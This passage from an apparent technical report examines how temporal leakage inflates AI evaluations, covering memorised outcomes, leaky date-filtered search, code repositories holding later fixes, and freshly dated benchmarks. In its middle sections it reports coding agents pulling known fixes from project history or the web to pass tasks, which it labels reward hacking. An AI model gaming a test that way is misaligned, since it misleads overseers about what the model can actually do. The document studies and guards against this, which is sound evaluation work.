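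If the tester assumes only that leakage doesn't increase the average error, L can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − m, which is 0.85 in this example. More questions would make m more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. Equal scores on both sides of the cutoff don't prove that a test is clean either. For example, the older questions may have been harder, and leakage may have reduced their error from 0.25 to 0.20.

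### How much a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome fully to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie describe partial recall as a pull from the honest forecast f towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w) × f + w × Y,

where w is 0 if the model recalls nothing and 1 if it recalls the outcome fully. If b₀ = (f − Y)² is the error of the honest forecast, the error after the pull is (1 − w)² × b₀. The model therefore gains

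b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w × (2 − w).

A forecast of 0.6, made without recall of the outcome, has a squared error of 0.16 if the event happened. If recall moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the error falls to 0.04. That reduction of 0.12 is 75% of the 0.16 reduction that full recall would bring. Moving the forecast only 30% of the way (w = 0.3) brings 51% of the full reduction.

The gain from recall also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the model would have forecast 0.95 without recall and the event happened, full recall reduces the squared error by only 0.0025. If it would have forecast 0.2, recall that moves the forecast halfway to 1 reduces the error by 0.48. Two tests with the same share of memorised outcomes can therefore overstate performance by very different amounts.

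The 75% figure applies only to squared errors, but many office tasks either succeed or fail. If an agent would complete a share p of its tasks without recall, and it reproduces a memorised solution with probability w, its success rate rises by w × (1 − p). An agent that would complete 70% of its tasks without recall, and that recalls the solution half the time, would score 85%. That gain of 15 percentage points is half the gain from full recall.

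To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same general text, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's had them removed. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64, across 988 questions.

The copy with the outcomes gained nothing on questions without documents. One document reduced its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten comparisons. The formula overestimated the gain most on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had seen.

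### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the test, such as the date of the model's training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move further past the cutoff, while memorised outcomes stop there. A tester can therefore compare the model's error on questions from just before and just after the cutoff, such as 90 days on each side. If the error is 0.14 immediately before and 0.20 immediately after, the jump of 0.06 is an estimate of the leakage at that point.

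This estimate is valid only if the cutoff date is right and nothing else changes around that date. If the finance director lowered the approval limit in the same month, an office agent's error could jump without any leakage. The estimate also covers only tasks near the cutoff. It can be too low because outcomes from the last weeks before the cutoff have had little time to enter the training text, and because some outcomes after the cutoff were practically decided before it.

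The jump can also overstate the effect of leakage. In the experiment with planted leaks, the copy with the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 and the other copy one of 0.012, so the method detected the leak, but the true average gain per question was only 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model became more inclined to answer "no" to every question. This lowered its score only a little before the cutoff, when few answers were "yes", but more afterwards, when about 36% were. The jump is therefore more reliable for detecting leakage than for deciding how much to correct the score.

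### Comparing with a model that has an earlier cutoff

The other method uses a second model whose cutoff comes before the whole test period, so it can't have memorised any of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test has an error of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.21 on later ones, while the second model's errors on the same two sets are 0.20 and 0.22. Memorisation can't explain the second model's increase of 0.02. Subtracting that from the first model's increase of 0.06 leaves 0.04 as the estimated leakage, so the corrected error for the older questions is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19.

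The second model can be worse overall, but the method assumes that without leakage its error would change by the same amount as the tested model's error. An old, weak model may make little use of recent knowledge, so its error hardly changes and the method counts the effect of recency as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tested a Qwen3.5 model this way, the estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the second model and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero.

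They applied versions of both methods to models released by several developers:

| Test | Models under test | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in forecasting score at the model's own cutoff, compared with two models that have later cutoffs | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | −0.051 to +0.034, none significant |
| Change in forecasting score, compared with GPT-5 | Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | −0.034 to +0.020, none significantly above zero |
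| Jump in forecasting score, compared with forecasts stored before the outcomes | GPT-5.5 | +0.078, significant |
| Jump in the share of programming problems solved | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.090 and +0.095, both significant |

The results in the first two rows don't rule out leakage in those models. The smallest effect the tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. Planting 64 documents per question had produced an average gain of 0.063, so even heavy leakage could have gone unnoticed. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026. Zhang and Stadie compared questions from before and after July 2025, and equal leakage on both sides of that date would have cancelled out.

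The estimate of GPT-5.5's leakage depends on which forecasts it is compared with. Two earlier models in the same family made the stored forecasts before anyone knew the answers. The comparison models in the first row had cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorised many of the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, which would hide part of its leakage. The finding still rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same comparison showed jumps of up to 0.048 in size at dates with no cutoff. Some leakage in GPT-5.5 seems likely, but its size is uncertain. An office that stores its agents' answers before the outcomes are known could use them as the same kind of clean reference when testing later models.

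Each programming problem carries the date of the contest it came from. Both models did unexpectedly well on problems from before their own cutoffs, and neither showed a significant jump at any other date tested. The method worked less well for four newer models, none of which showed a clear leak at its cutoff. The estimate for GPT-5 was −0.119 because the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 did on later problems, which breaks the assumption that both sides would have changed equally.

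### Checking an agent's reasons claim by claim

The methods described so far estimate leakage over a whole set of tasks. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leakage in individual predictions. They ask a model to explain its prediction, divide the explanation into claims and find the earliest date on which each claim could have been public knowledge. They count a claim as leaked if that date is later than the as-of date.

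Some leaked claims matter more than others, so each one gets a Shapley value φ. This is the average change in the prediction score when the claim is added to a set of other claims, taken over all possible orders of adding them. The measure of leakage is the leaked claims' share of the total influence:

leaked share = Σ |φ| over leaked claims / Σ |φ| over all claims.

Suppose an agent predicts, as of 1 March, that a supplier will miss a delivery. It gives three reasons: the supplier was late twice last year, the goods come from overseas, and the supplier filed for bankruptcy in April. If their Shapley values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the leaked share is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%.

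Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions whose outcomes the models could have memorised. With only an instruction to ignore later information, the average leaked share was 5.2% for Qwen3.5, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 827 questions with outcomes after all the models' cutoffs, the average was 0.2% to 0.6%, which suggests that the method rarely detects leakage where there is none.

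They also built TimeSPEC to remove leaked claims. It drafts a prediction using a date-restricted search, which can itself return later information. It then checks every claim and looks for older evidence to replace the leaked ones. Finally, it makes the final prediction from the approved claims alone. The leaked share fell to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%.

The effect on performance depended on the task. Zhang and colleagues tried three tasks with Qwen3.5, each with its own performance measure on which 1 is perfect:

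| Task | Leaked share, instruction only | Performance | Leaked share, TimeSPEC | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020 | 26.0% | 0.704 | 12.2% | 0.613 |
| Predict basketball players' salaries | 58.5% | 0.635 | 12.8% | 0.695 |
| Predict US Supreme Court decisions | 11.7% | 0.815 | 5.9% | 0.818 |

In December 2019, nobody could have foreseen the pandemic's effect on share prices, so much of the model's apparent skill at ranking stocks probably came from memory. Removing leaked claims made almost no difference for court decisions, which depend more on older precedents. The rise in performance on salaries doesn't mean memory was useless there, because TimeSPEC could also search for older contracts. When the model reviewed its own claims without searching, performance fell by 0.080 on salaries, 0.102 on stocks and 0.002 on court decisions.

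The method works only if the model's stated reasons are the ones behind its decision. An agent could reject a supplier because of a bankruptcy in its training data but mention only late deliveries, and every claim in its explanation would pass the check. TimeSPEC has a similar weakness, since a language model makes the final prediction and restricting the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system blocks leaked information but leaves it in the model.

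### Models trained only on text up to a set date

Some researchers avoid the problem by training language models only on text from before a chosen cutoff date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch for *DatedGPT*, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Models usually learn to follow instructions from examples written by people or newer models, and those examples could reintroduce facts from after the cutoff. Yan and colleagues therefore made the examples from each year's own documents, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words.

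A series like this can measure how much knowing the future helps. The researchers had the models judge whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated trading on the answers. Using the previous year's model to judge each year's headlines gave a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 3.20. Using the 2024 model to judge all the headlines, including those from ten years earlier, gave 3.65. Part of the increase may be due to the newer models' slightly better general language ability, as measured by tests.

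Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger series with up to 4 billion parameters. Their results are more mixed than their claim that date limits reduce performance very little. On seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge, their 2024 model averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. It was within about 1 point of Gemma on a test of everyday physical reasoning but 27 points behind on easy science questions.

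Date-limited models also exist for much earlier periods. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, which also keeps it from confusing the meanings a phrase had in different eras. The models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) have cutoffs from 1999 onwards. The paper suggests comparing them with ordinary models of similar size to estimate how far knowledge from after the cutoff raises a score. But this comparison can overestimate the effect if the date-limited model is weaker in general, as happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

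A language model can learn about later events even when its training data is deliberately limited by date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The developers filtered out documents with signs of later origin, yet the model can still produce some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. On average, the model still predicted descriptions of events after 1930 less accurately than descriptions of earlier ones, so a check based on averages can miss individual leaks.

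These models are more useful for measuring leakage than for doing office work. Kelly and colleagues' largest model can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, so an invoice, its purchase order and the approval rules might not all fit. An office that wants to deploy a current model can't test a date-limited one instead, because the test would measure a different and much weaker agent.

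## Search results, code history and other tools that reveal later events

An agent whose model has no knowledge of the test period can still look up what happened during it. In the example of the February deposit, the agent could learn of the supplier's April bankruptcy by searching the web, querying the supplier database or reading old messages, even if the model's training text ended in January.

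### Web searches limited by date

Testers usually limit searches to pages from before the as-of date, but Paleka and colleagues warn that search engines apply this limit unreliably. Website owners edit pages without changing the publication date, old articles appear next to new comments and links, and the engine may not have a record of when a page first went online. In one search limited to January to September 2024, a result dated January mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

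Later events can also affect which old pages appear first. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, pages about US politics ranked high, although the date became strongly linked to politics only in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic. An agent asked in a backtest about risks to a supplier in Wuhan could get a hint of the pandemic from that ranking, even if every page listed really predated the cutoff. These examples suggest that later events influenced the rankings but don't prove it, because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 for comparison.

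*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. The researchers took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and used the day each question opened as its as-of date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, which the researchers ran through Google and DuckDuckGo with date filters, collecting about 100 pages per question. The model gpt-oss-120b then scored each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

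| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's score matched the human score on 76% of the 134 pages that people also scored, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The leakage percentages are therefore approximate. Leakage was worse for older as-of dates, which leave more time for pages to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the as-of date was in 2021, compared with 27% for 2025.

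Some of the leaks would be hard for any filter to catch. A list of related stories beside a 2016 article mentioned a missile launch from December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. For a question from 2021 about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025, which gave away the answer because it listed no war.

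### How much the leaked pages help

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. Without any pages, its Brier score was 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With only clean pages it was 0.242, and with only the pages that gave major clues or the answer it was 0.108. On these questions, almost all the benefit of searching came from later information.

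The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary backtest. The researchers chose questions that had a revealing page, and they gave the model about five leaked pages without the 70 or so clean ones. In an ordinary backtest, an agent would have to find the leaked pages in a list that also included the clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested date-filtered search on the questions whose outcomes came after every model's training cutoff. The search raised the share of the models' reasons that contained leaked information from under 1% to 16.7–18.5%, and TimeSPEC reduced that share to 2.7–4.2%.

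In a test on older questions, searching provided useful, legitimate evidence. It raised Qwen3.5's average score (1 minus the Brier score) from 0.805 to 0.854, and TimeSPEC, which also searches, still reached 0.839.

### Databases and records that show later values

Databases can contain corrected figures under old dates. Enron drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998–2001 in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer show the original figures. An agent that used one of these databases when tested on an investment decision from 2000 would see figures that no investor had at the time.

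Office systems often store only the current value of each field. The supplier's entry may now be marked "blocked" with a credit limit of zero, both entered after the bankruptcy. An old invoice may carry a category that an auditor assigned months later. If the system logs every change, the office can rebuild each record as it stood on the as-of date. Otherwise it has to leave out every field that staff might have changed since then, including some that the agent would have had in actual use.

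### Test questions chosen with hindsight

The choice of test questions can give away answers even when the tools reveal nothing about later events, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth's age. Writing questions from old news articles creates a different problem, because news mostly reports things that happened. One benchmark asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes.

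Paleka and colleagues tested how much such clues help by training a small language model from 2021 on the benchmark's earlier questions and testing it on later ones, without giving it any documents. It answered up to 80% of four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, it was right only 55% of the time for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, a similar site, compared with 50% for guessing.

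An office could make the same mistake by taking its test invoices from an auditor's list of problems, because an agent that flagged every invoice would do very well. Using all the invoices that arrived on randomly chosen days would avoid this.

### Code repositories that contained the fix

The best-documented leaks of this kind are in tests of coding agents. In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, an agent receives a software project as it stood just before its developers fixed a bug, and has to fix the bug itself. The project comes with its history of saved changes, or commits. In several of these benchmarks, that history also contained later commits, including the developers' fix.

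According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developer of that coding model first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, then corrected it to 76.2%. The first test had used outdated copies of the benchmark's environment that let the model see later commits. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from the environments.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes the same fault in SWE-bench-Multilingual, where the environment setup code had removed later history only from Python projects. The researchers removed it from the other projects and retested eight models on 300 tasks. No model's score rose, and the largest drop was 8.0 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7.

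Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, made the most detailed comparison, on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench-Pro. They ran each model five times in the public environment and compared the results with runs in which they had removed the later history and left the project's files unchanged. The agents had no internet access. These are the success rates for six of the 17 models:

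| Model | Public environment | Later history removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57% | 57.45% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

The leak helped only models that read the history while working. Of the 13 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the scores of ten changed by no more than 1.12 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from third place to eighth. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the history before editing any file, its success rate in the public environment rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Some of that gain may have come from legitimate use of earlier commits. A prompt change can therefore seem to improve an agent's skill when it mainly leads the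 agent to the answer more often.

Agents with internet access can find a task's known fix online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. An automated reviewer read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

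Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points, much less than the 63% might suggest. The score would have dropped to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks on which it retrieved the fix, so it could evidently solve most of them without help. The restrictions may also have blocked harmless documentation, in which case leakage accounts for less than 14 points.

Opus 4.6 lost almost 7 points in the tests by Gupta and colleagues but less than 1 in Cursor's. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompts, and the two teams also used different control programs around the model. A leak may therefore affect two agents built on the same model by different amounts.

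Private projects can leak later changes too. When the software vendor Superconductor built a benchmark from its own past work, it found agents searching for the finished change. Installed software can also reveal that a fix exists. In one of Cursor's tests, the environment contained a version of a program that already included the bug fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that a fix existed and went looking for it.

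### Snapshots, filters and recorded responses

A frozen snapshot is a copy of web pages or files saved before the outcomes were known. It prevents later edits from reaching the agent, but someone has to save the pages in time, without being sure which ones a future agent will request. El Lahib and colleagues recommend snapshots but didn't test them. They also describe a system from the company FutureSearch that returns only saved pages but orders them using today's Google rankings, which can still reflect later events.

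To keep search results from revealing later events, a tester can build an index of dated sources, such as news articles, and rank them with a simple word-matching method or an older language model. Paleka and colleagues warn that this may give much worse search results. The test would then understate what an agent with a modern search engine can do.

Another option is to keep live search and have a model discard any result that contains later information. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 results that had passed such a filter and found that 137 of them, or 1.37%, still stated a later fact. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. A rate this low can still affect many tasks. If an agent reads 20 results and leaks occur independently, the chance of at least one is

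1 − (1 − 0.0137)²⁰ = 24%.

Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that figure. An audit in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) flagged at least one result for 14 (18%) of the 76 questions that involved web search.

Filtering can make a score too high even if it catches every leak. Suppose a January article predicted that a supplier would recover, and in April an editor added news of the supplier's bankruptcy. The filter removes the whole article, so an agent tested as if it were February never sees the optimistic prediction that might have misled it.

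The office can record responses from databases and other business tools as they happen and replay them in later tests. In February, for example, it could save what the supplier database returned for every invoice. The recordings preserve the values staff saw, but only for the queries they made. If the agent asks for a supplier's payment history and no employee did, the tester has to return an error, invent an answer or query today's database. Returning an error penalises the agent for being more thorough than the staff.

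For code, testers disagree about how much history to remove. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) removes all of it and warns that blocking only web search or only the history is not enough, because an agent can find the same fix through either. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access and the usual commands for reading history. If an agent's settings can't enforce the ban on history, it counts any successful run that used those commands as a failure. The paper acknowledges that agents lose some background, such as pages linked from a bug report.

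Removing a project's entire code history also removes legitimate evidence. If a feature worked last year and is broken now, developers look at what changed in between. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes removing only the history after the original bug report and blocking network access. *SWE-Time* (2026) also keeps the earlier history, because some of its tasks require agents to find the change that caused a fault. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) freezes the agent's search index on the same date as the project, since an up-to-date index could describe files that didn't exist yet.

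### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what an agent did and what its tools returned, so it can show leaks that nobody anticipated. The reviewer has to distinguish later history from permitted history, such as a commit from before the task's starting point. *FrogNano* (2026) gives its reviewers rules for this and treats the date of a retrieved commit as the strongest single sign.

Reading every transcript is often impractical, but a sample can rule out frequent leaks. If a share r of runs contain a leak and a reviewer notices a share s of those, the chance of finding none in n independent runs is

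(1 − r × s)ⁿ.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that if human reviewers notice 80% of problems, about 75 transcripts without a problem are enough to rule out a rate of 5% or more. An automated scanner that notices only half needs about 120. In both cases, the chance of missing a problem that affects 5% of runs is just under 5%. A leak rate slightly below 5% could still raise a score by almost 5 percentage points if every leak turned a failure into a success.

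Mohl and colleagues' scanners found faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a random manual check would probably have missed. The scanners also missed other faults, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks. The sample should come from the agent that the office plans to use, because agents differ greatly in whether they look at the code history. Reviewers are unlikely to notice a biased search ranking, because each page in the transcript can look normal.

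### What a frozen test leaves out

Live tools make a test harder to repeat. Mohl and colleagues mention that some tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, contain broken links. Gupta and colleagues report that some SWE-bench Verified tasks occasionally fail because an outside website doesn't respond, even when the agent's work is fine. A frozen copy removes this noise, but a deployed agent will have to cope with broken links and slow websites.

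A frozen environment also does not change while the agent works. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests coding agents on projects that change partway through a task, for instance when another person makes a valid edit that the agent must preserve. In the accounts office, a colleague might pay an invoice while the agent is still checking it. An agent that reads the payment status only at the start would pass a test on frozen records but pay the supplier twice in real use.

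Cutting off the internet can also make the test differ from the job. If the office's developers use a public software library, an agent that finds a published fix for a bug in it has done good work, as long as the fix existed on the as-of date. Blocking internet access prevents the leak, but it also prevents the agent from finding such fixes. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this access, and recommends that teams decide what behaviour they want to measure and describe the setup when they report a score.

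## Agent benchmarks built from newly dated tasks

Deleting a project's later history and blocking internet access do not remove solutions that the model memorised in training. Memorisation is especially likely with public benchmarks, because people copy and discuss their tasks online for years. Some benchmark developers therefore collect new tasks continually and record the date of each one. They score a model on tasks dated after its training cutoff or, more strictly, after its release.

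Models often do worse on these tasks than on older benchmarks. The new tasks may be harder, come from other projects or have gone through a different filter, so lower scores alone don't establish the common conclusion that the models had memorised the older benchmarks.

### How much of the older benchmarks was in training data

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, compared 83 coding benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, a code model whose developers published that data. Software flagged similar texts, and experienced programmers checked the flagged pairs by hand. On average, 4.8% of the tasks in a Python benchmark were in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. A few benchmarks had much more overlap:

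| Benchmark | Share of tasks in StarCoder's training data |
|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | 55.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10.6% |
| SWE-bench | 8.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0% |

StarCoder's training data contained a complete copy of QuixBugs. SWE-bench didn't exist yet when StarCoder's developers gathered that data, but the data already included some of the bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub that SWE-bench's tasks are based on. LiveCodeBench had 0% overlap because StarCoder's code dates from 2015 to 2022 and LiveCodeBench's problems start in May 2023. Newer models may have seen far more of all these benchmarks.

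StarCoder's 7-billion-parameter version solved 4.4% of the leaked problems in APPS, another benchmark, on the first try, compared with 0.9% of the others. This is weak evidence for an effect of leakage, because APPS had only 108 leaked problems and 4.4% of them is fewer than five. Zhou and colleagues also don't describe matching the two groups by difficulty.

An experiment that Zhang and Stadie re-analysed gives a better estimate of how much leakage raises accuracy. The developers of the Hubble models trained two copies of a model on the same text, but inserted test questions with their answers into one copy's data. Inserting a question once raised accuracy on those questions by about 1 percentage point, inserting it 16 times raised it by 21 points, and inserting it 256 times raised it by 40. Leakage can raise accuracy a lot, but the amount depends heavily on how often the answer appears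 in the training data.

### Gathering, dating and scoring new coding tasks

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, built an automated process for turning bug fixes on GitHub into tasks:

1. Download code changes that resolve a bug report. The first round covered about 450,000 changes linked to reports from before May 2025.
2. Keep changes that developers accepted into the project, that touch 1 to 15 files and that add or modify tests. About 153,400 remained.
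3. Have a language model write installation instructions, and correct them if the installation fails. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
4. Run the tests. At least one must fail before the developers' fix, and all of them must pass afterwards.
5. Have another model estimate how clear the report is, how hard the task is and whether the tests are fair.

The process produced 21,336 Python tasks, and the researchers chose 294 of them for the benchmark. They run every model five times with the same simple control program and prompts. If a task is older than the model's release, the leaderboard marks the result as possibly contaminated.

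The last step of the process is the weakest. On 413 tasks that people had also rated, the model was right about clarity 79% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 80% of the time. On the fairness of the tests, the model was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

SWE-bench-Live works in a similar way but starts from popular projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a first release of 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all based on bug reports from January 2024 or later. An agent installs each project as it stood at the time, and a filter hides any software package released after that date. The researchers run the tests several times and drop tasks with inconsistent results.

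LiveCodeBench takes its problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its release date. The usual score is the share of problems a model solves on the first try. In the original paper, *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September 2023.

### Why a lower score on new tasks is not proof

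Both teams of researchers behind the GitHub benchmarks also ran models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 older tasks that people had checked by hand:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer tasks | Source of newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% | SWE-bench-Live |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | SWE-rebench |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | SWE-rebench |
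| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | SWE-rebench |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | SWE-rebench |

Every model did worse on the newer tasks, and the strongest ones lost about half their score. The agent and settings were the same for both tests in each row, so they don't explain the drop.

Differences in difficulty could lower an agent's score on new tasks even if it had memorised none of the old ones. On SWE-bench-Live, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the tasks whose known fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but fewer than 10% of those whose fix changed three or more files. An agent that solves 48% of small tasks and 8% of large ones would score 40% on a set of old tasks if 80% of them were small, but only 20% on a set of new tasks if 30% of them were small.

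Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23.0% of the new tasks from eight projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.9% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that agents may be overfitted to the SWE-bench projects. But the difference is only 4 points, and even on the eight shared projects the agent scored about 20 points below its result on SWE-bench Verified, so the choice of projects explains little of the drop.

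Badertdinov and colleagues' comparison by date also gives little evidence of memorisation. The success rate stayed roughly level for tasks from early 2024 to early 2025, even though the model came out in February 2025 and many of the earlier fixes could have been in its training data. The model may still have memorised SWE-bench Verified, whose solutions had probably spread more widely. The hand-checking of SWE-bench Verified could also account for much of the gap, because it removed unclear reports and unfair tests. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that their automated filter misses some badly described or unsolvable tasks, which lower scores.

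Faulty tasks can have a large effect on scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a repaired version of a harder coding benchmark, on which the best models now solve about 99% of 642 tasks. In one case, no system had solved the original task, but all five systems tested solved it once the instructions included a missing requirement.

### Comparisons that allow for difficulty

Comparing how other models' scores change between the same two periods is one way to allow for differences in task difficulty. Badertdinov and colleagues' results allow this comparison, although their paper doesn't present them as such a test. In their data, the four models released before March 2025 all scored slightly higher on tasks from March and April than on those from January, so the later tasks were apparently no harder. GPT-4.1, released in April, fell from 31.1% to 26.7%. The January tasks may have leaked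 into its training data, but this was the only noticeable fall among nine newer configurations. The reported margins also cover only variation between runs, not variation from which tasks happened to arrive in each period.

Zhang and Stadie used the same approach on LiveCodeBench to find the jumps of about 9 points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their comparison models had cutoffs in 2025 and could have been trained on problems from before and after the older models' cutoffs, so a change in the comparison models' scores would mainly reflect difficulty. The jumps are therefore better evidence of leakage than a simple drop in scores after the cutoff.

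*AlgoBench* (2026) compares programming problems with altered versions of the same problems. The scores for the altered versions below follow from the gaps it reports for GPT-4o:

| | Problems from 2020 | Problems from 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 82.4% | 63.8% | −18.6 |
| Altered version | 44.2% | 40.7% | −3.5 |

If the 2024 problems were harder, the altered versions should have become harder too, but scores on them fell by only 3.5 points. That leaves about 15 points that memorisation could explain. AlgoBench treats the whole gap between original and altered versions as a measure of possible memorisation, which probably overstates it. The gap was still 23 points in 2024, when most problems should have been new to a model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, so the alterations must have made the problems harder.

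Rewriting can also hide memorisation. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of question from the same mathematics and physics preprints. When models had to fill in words missing from a summary, they usually did worse on papers from after their cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, for instance, fell from 45.1% to 41.5%. When a language model turned theorems from the papers into multi-step problems, the eight models tested scored an average of 2.2 points higher on those from post-cutoff papers.

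The researchers also had a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, and the drop in scores after the cutoff disappeared. This suggests that models had partly relied on familiar wording, and that harder solutions had not caused the drop. The result is another reason equal scores before and after a cutoff don't prove that a test is clean.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published research findings, compares older and newer tasks within each difficulty level. With o4-mini, the agent's F1 on easy tasks was 64.6 before the cutoff and 42.1 after it, but on hard tasks it was 12.2 before and 20.1 after. With GPT-5, the results on easy tasks were almost equal. Neither model did consistently better on older tasks. However, only 40 tasks were divided among these groups, so the benchmark could easily have missed a moderate effect.

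A simpler check is to look for a sudden change in scores as the oldest problems are removed from the test. *InteractBench* (2026) found no such change for six models on interactive programming problems. But it averaged scores over all problems released after each cut year, which can hide a change at one model's training cutoff.

### Forecasts and trades recorded before the outcome

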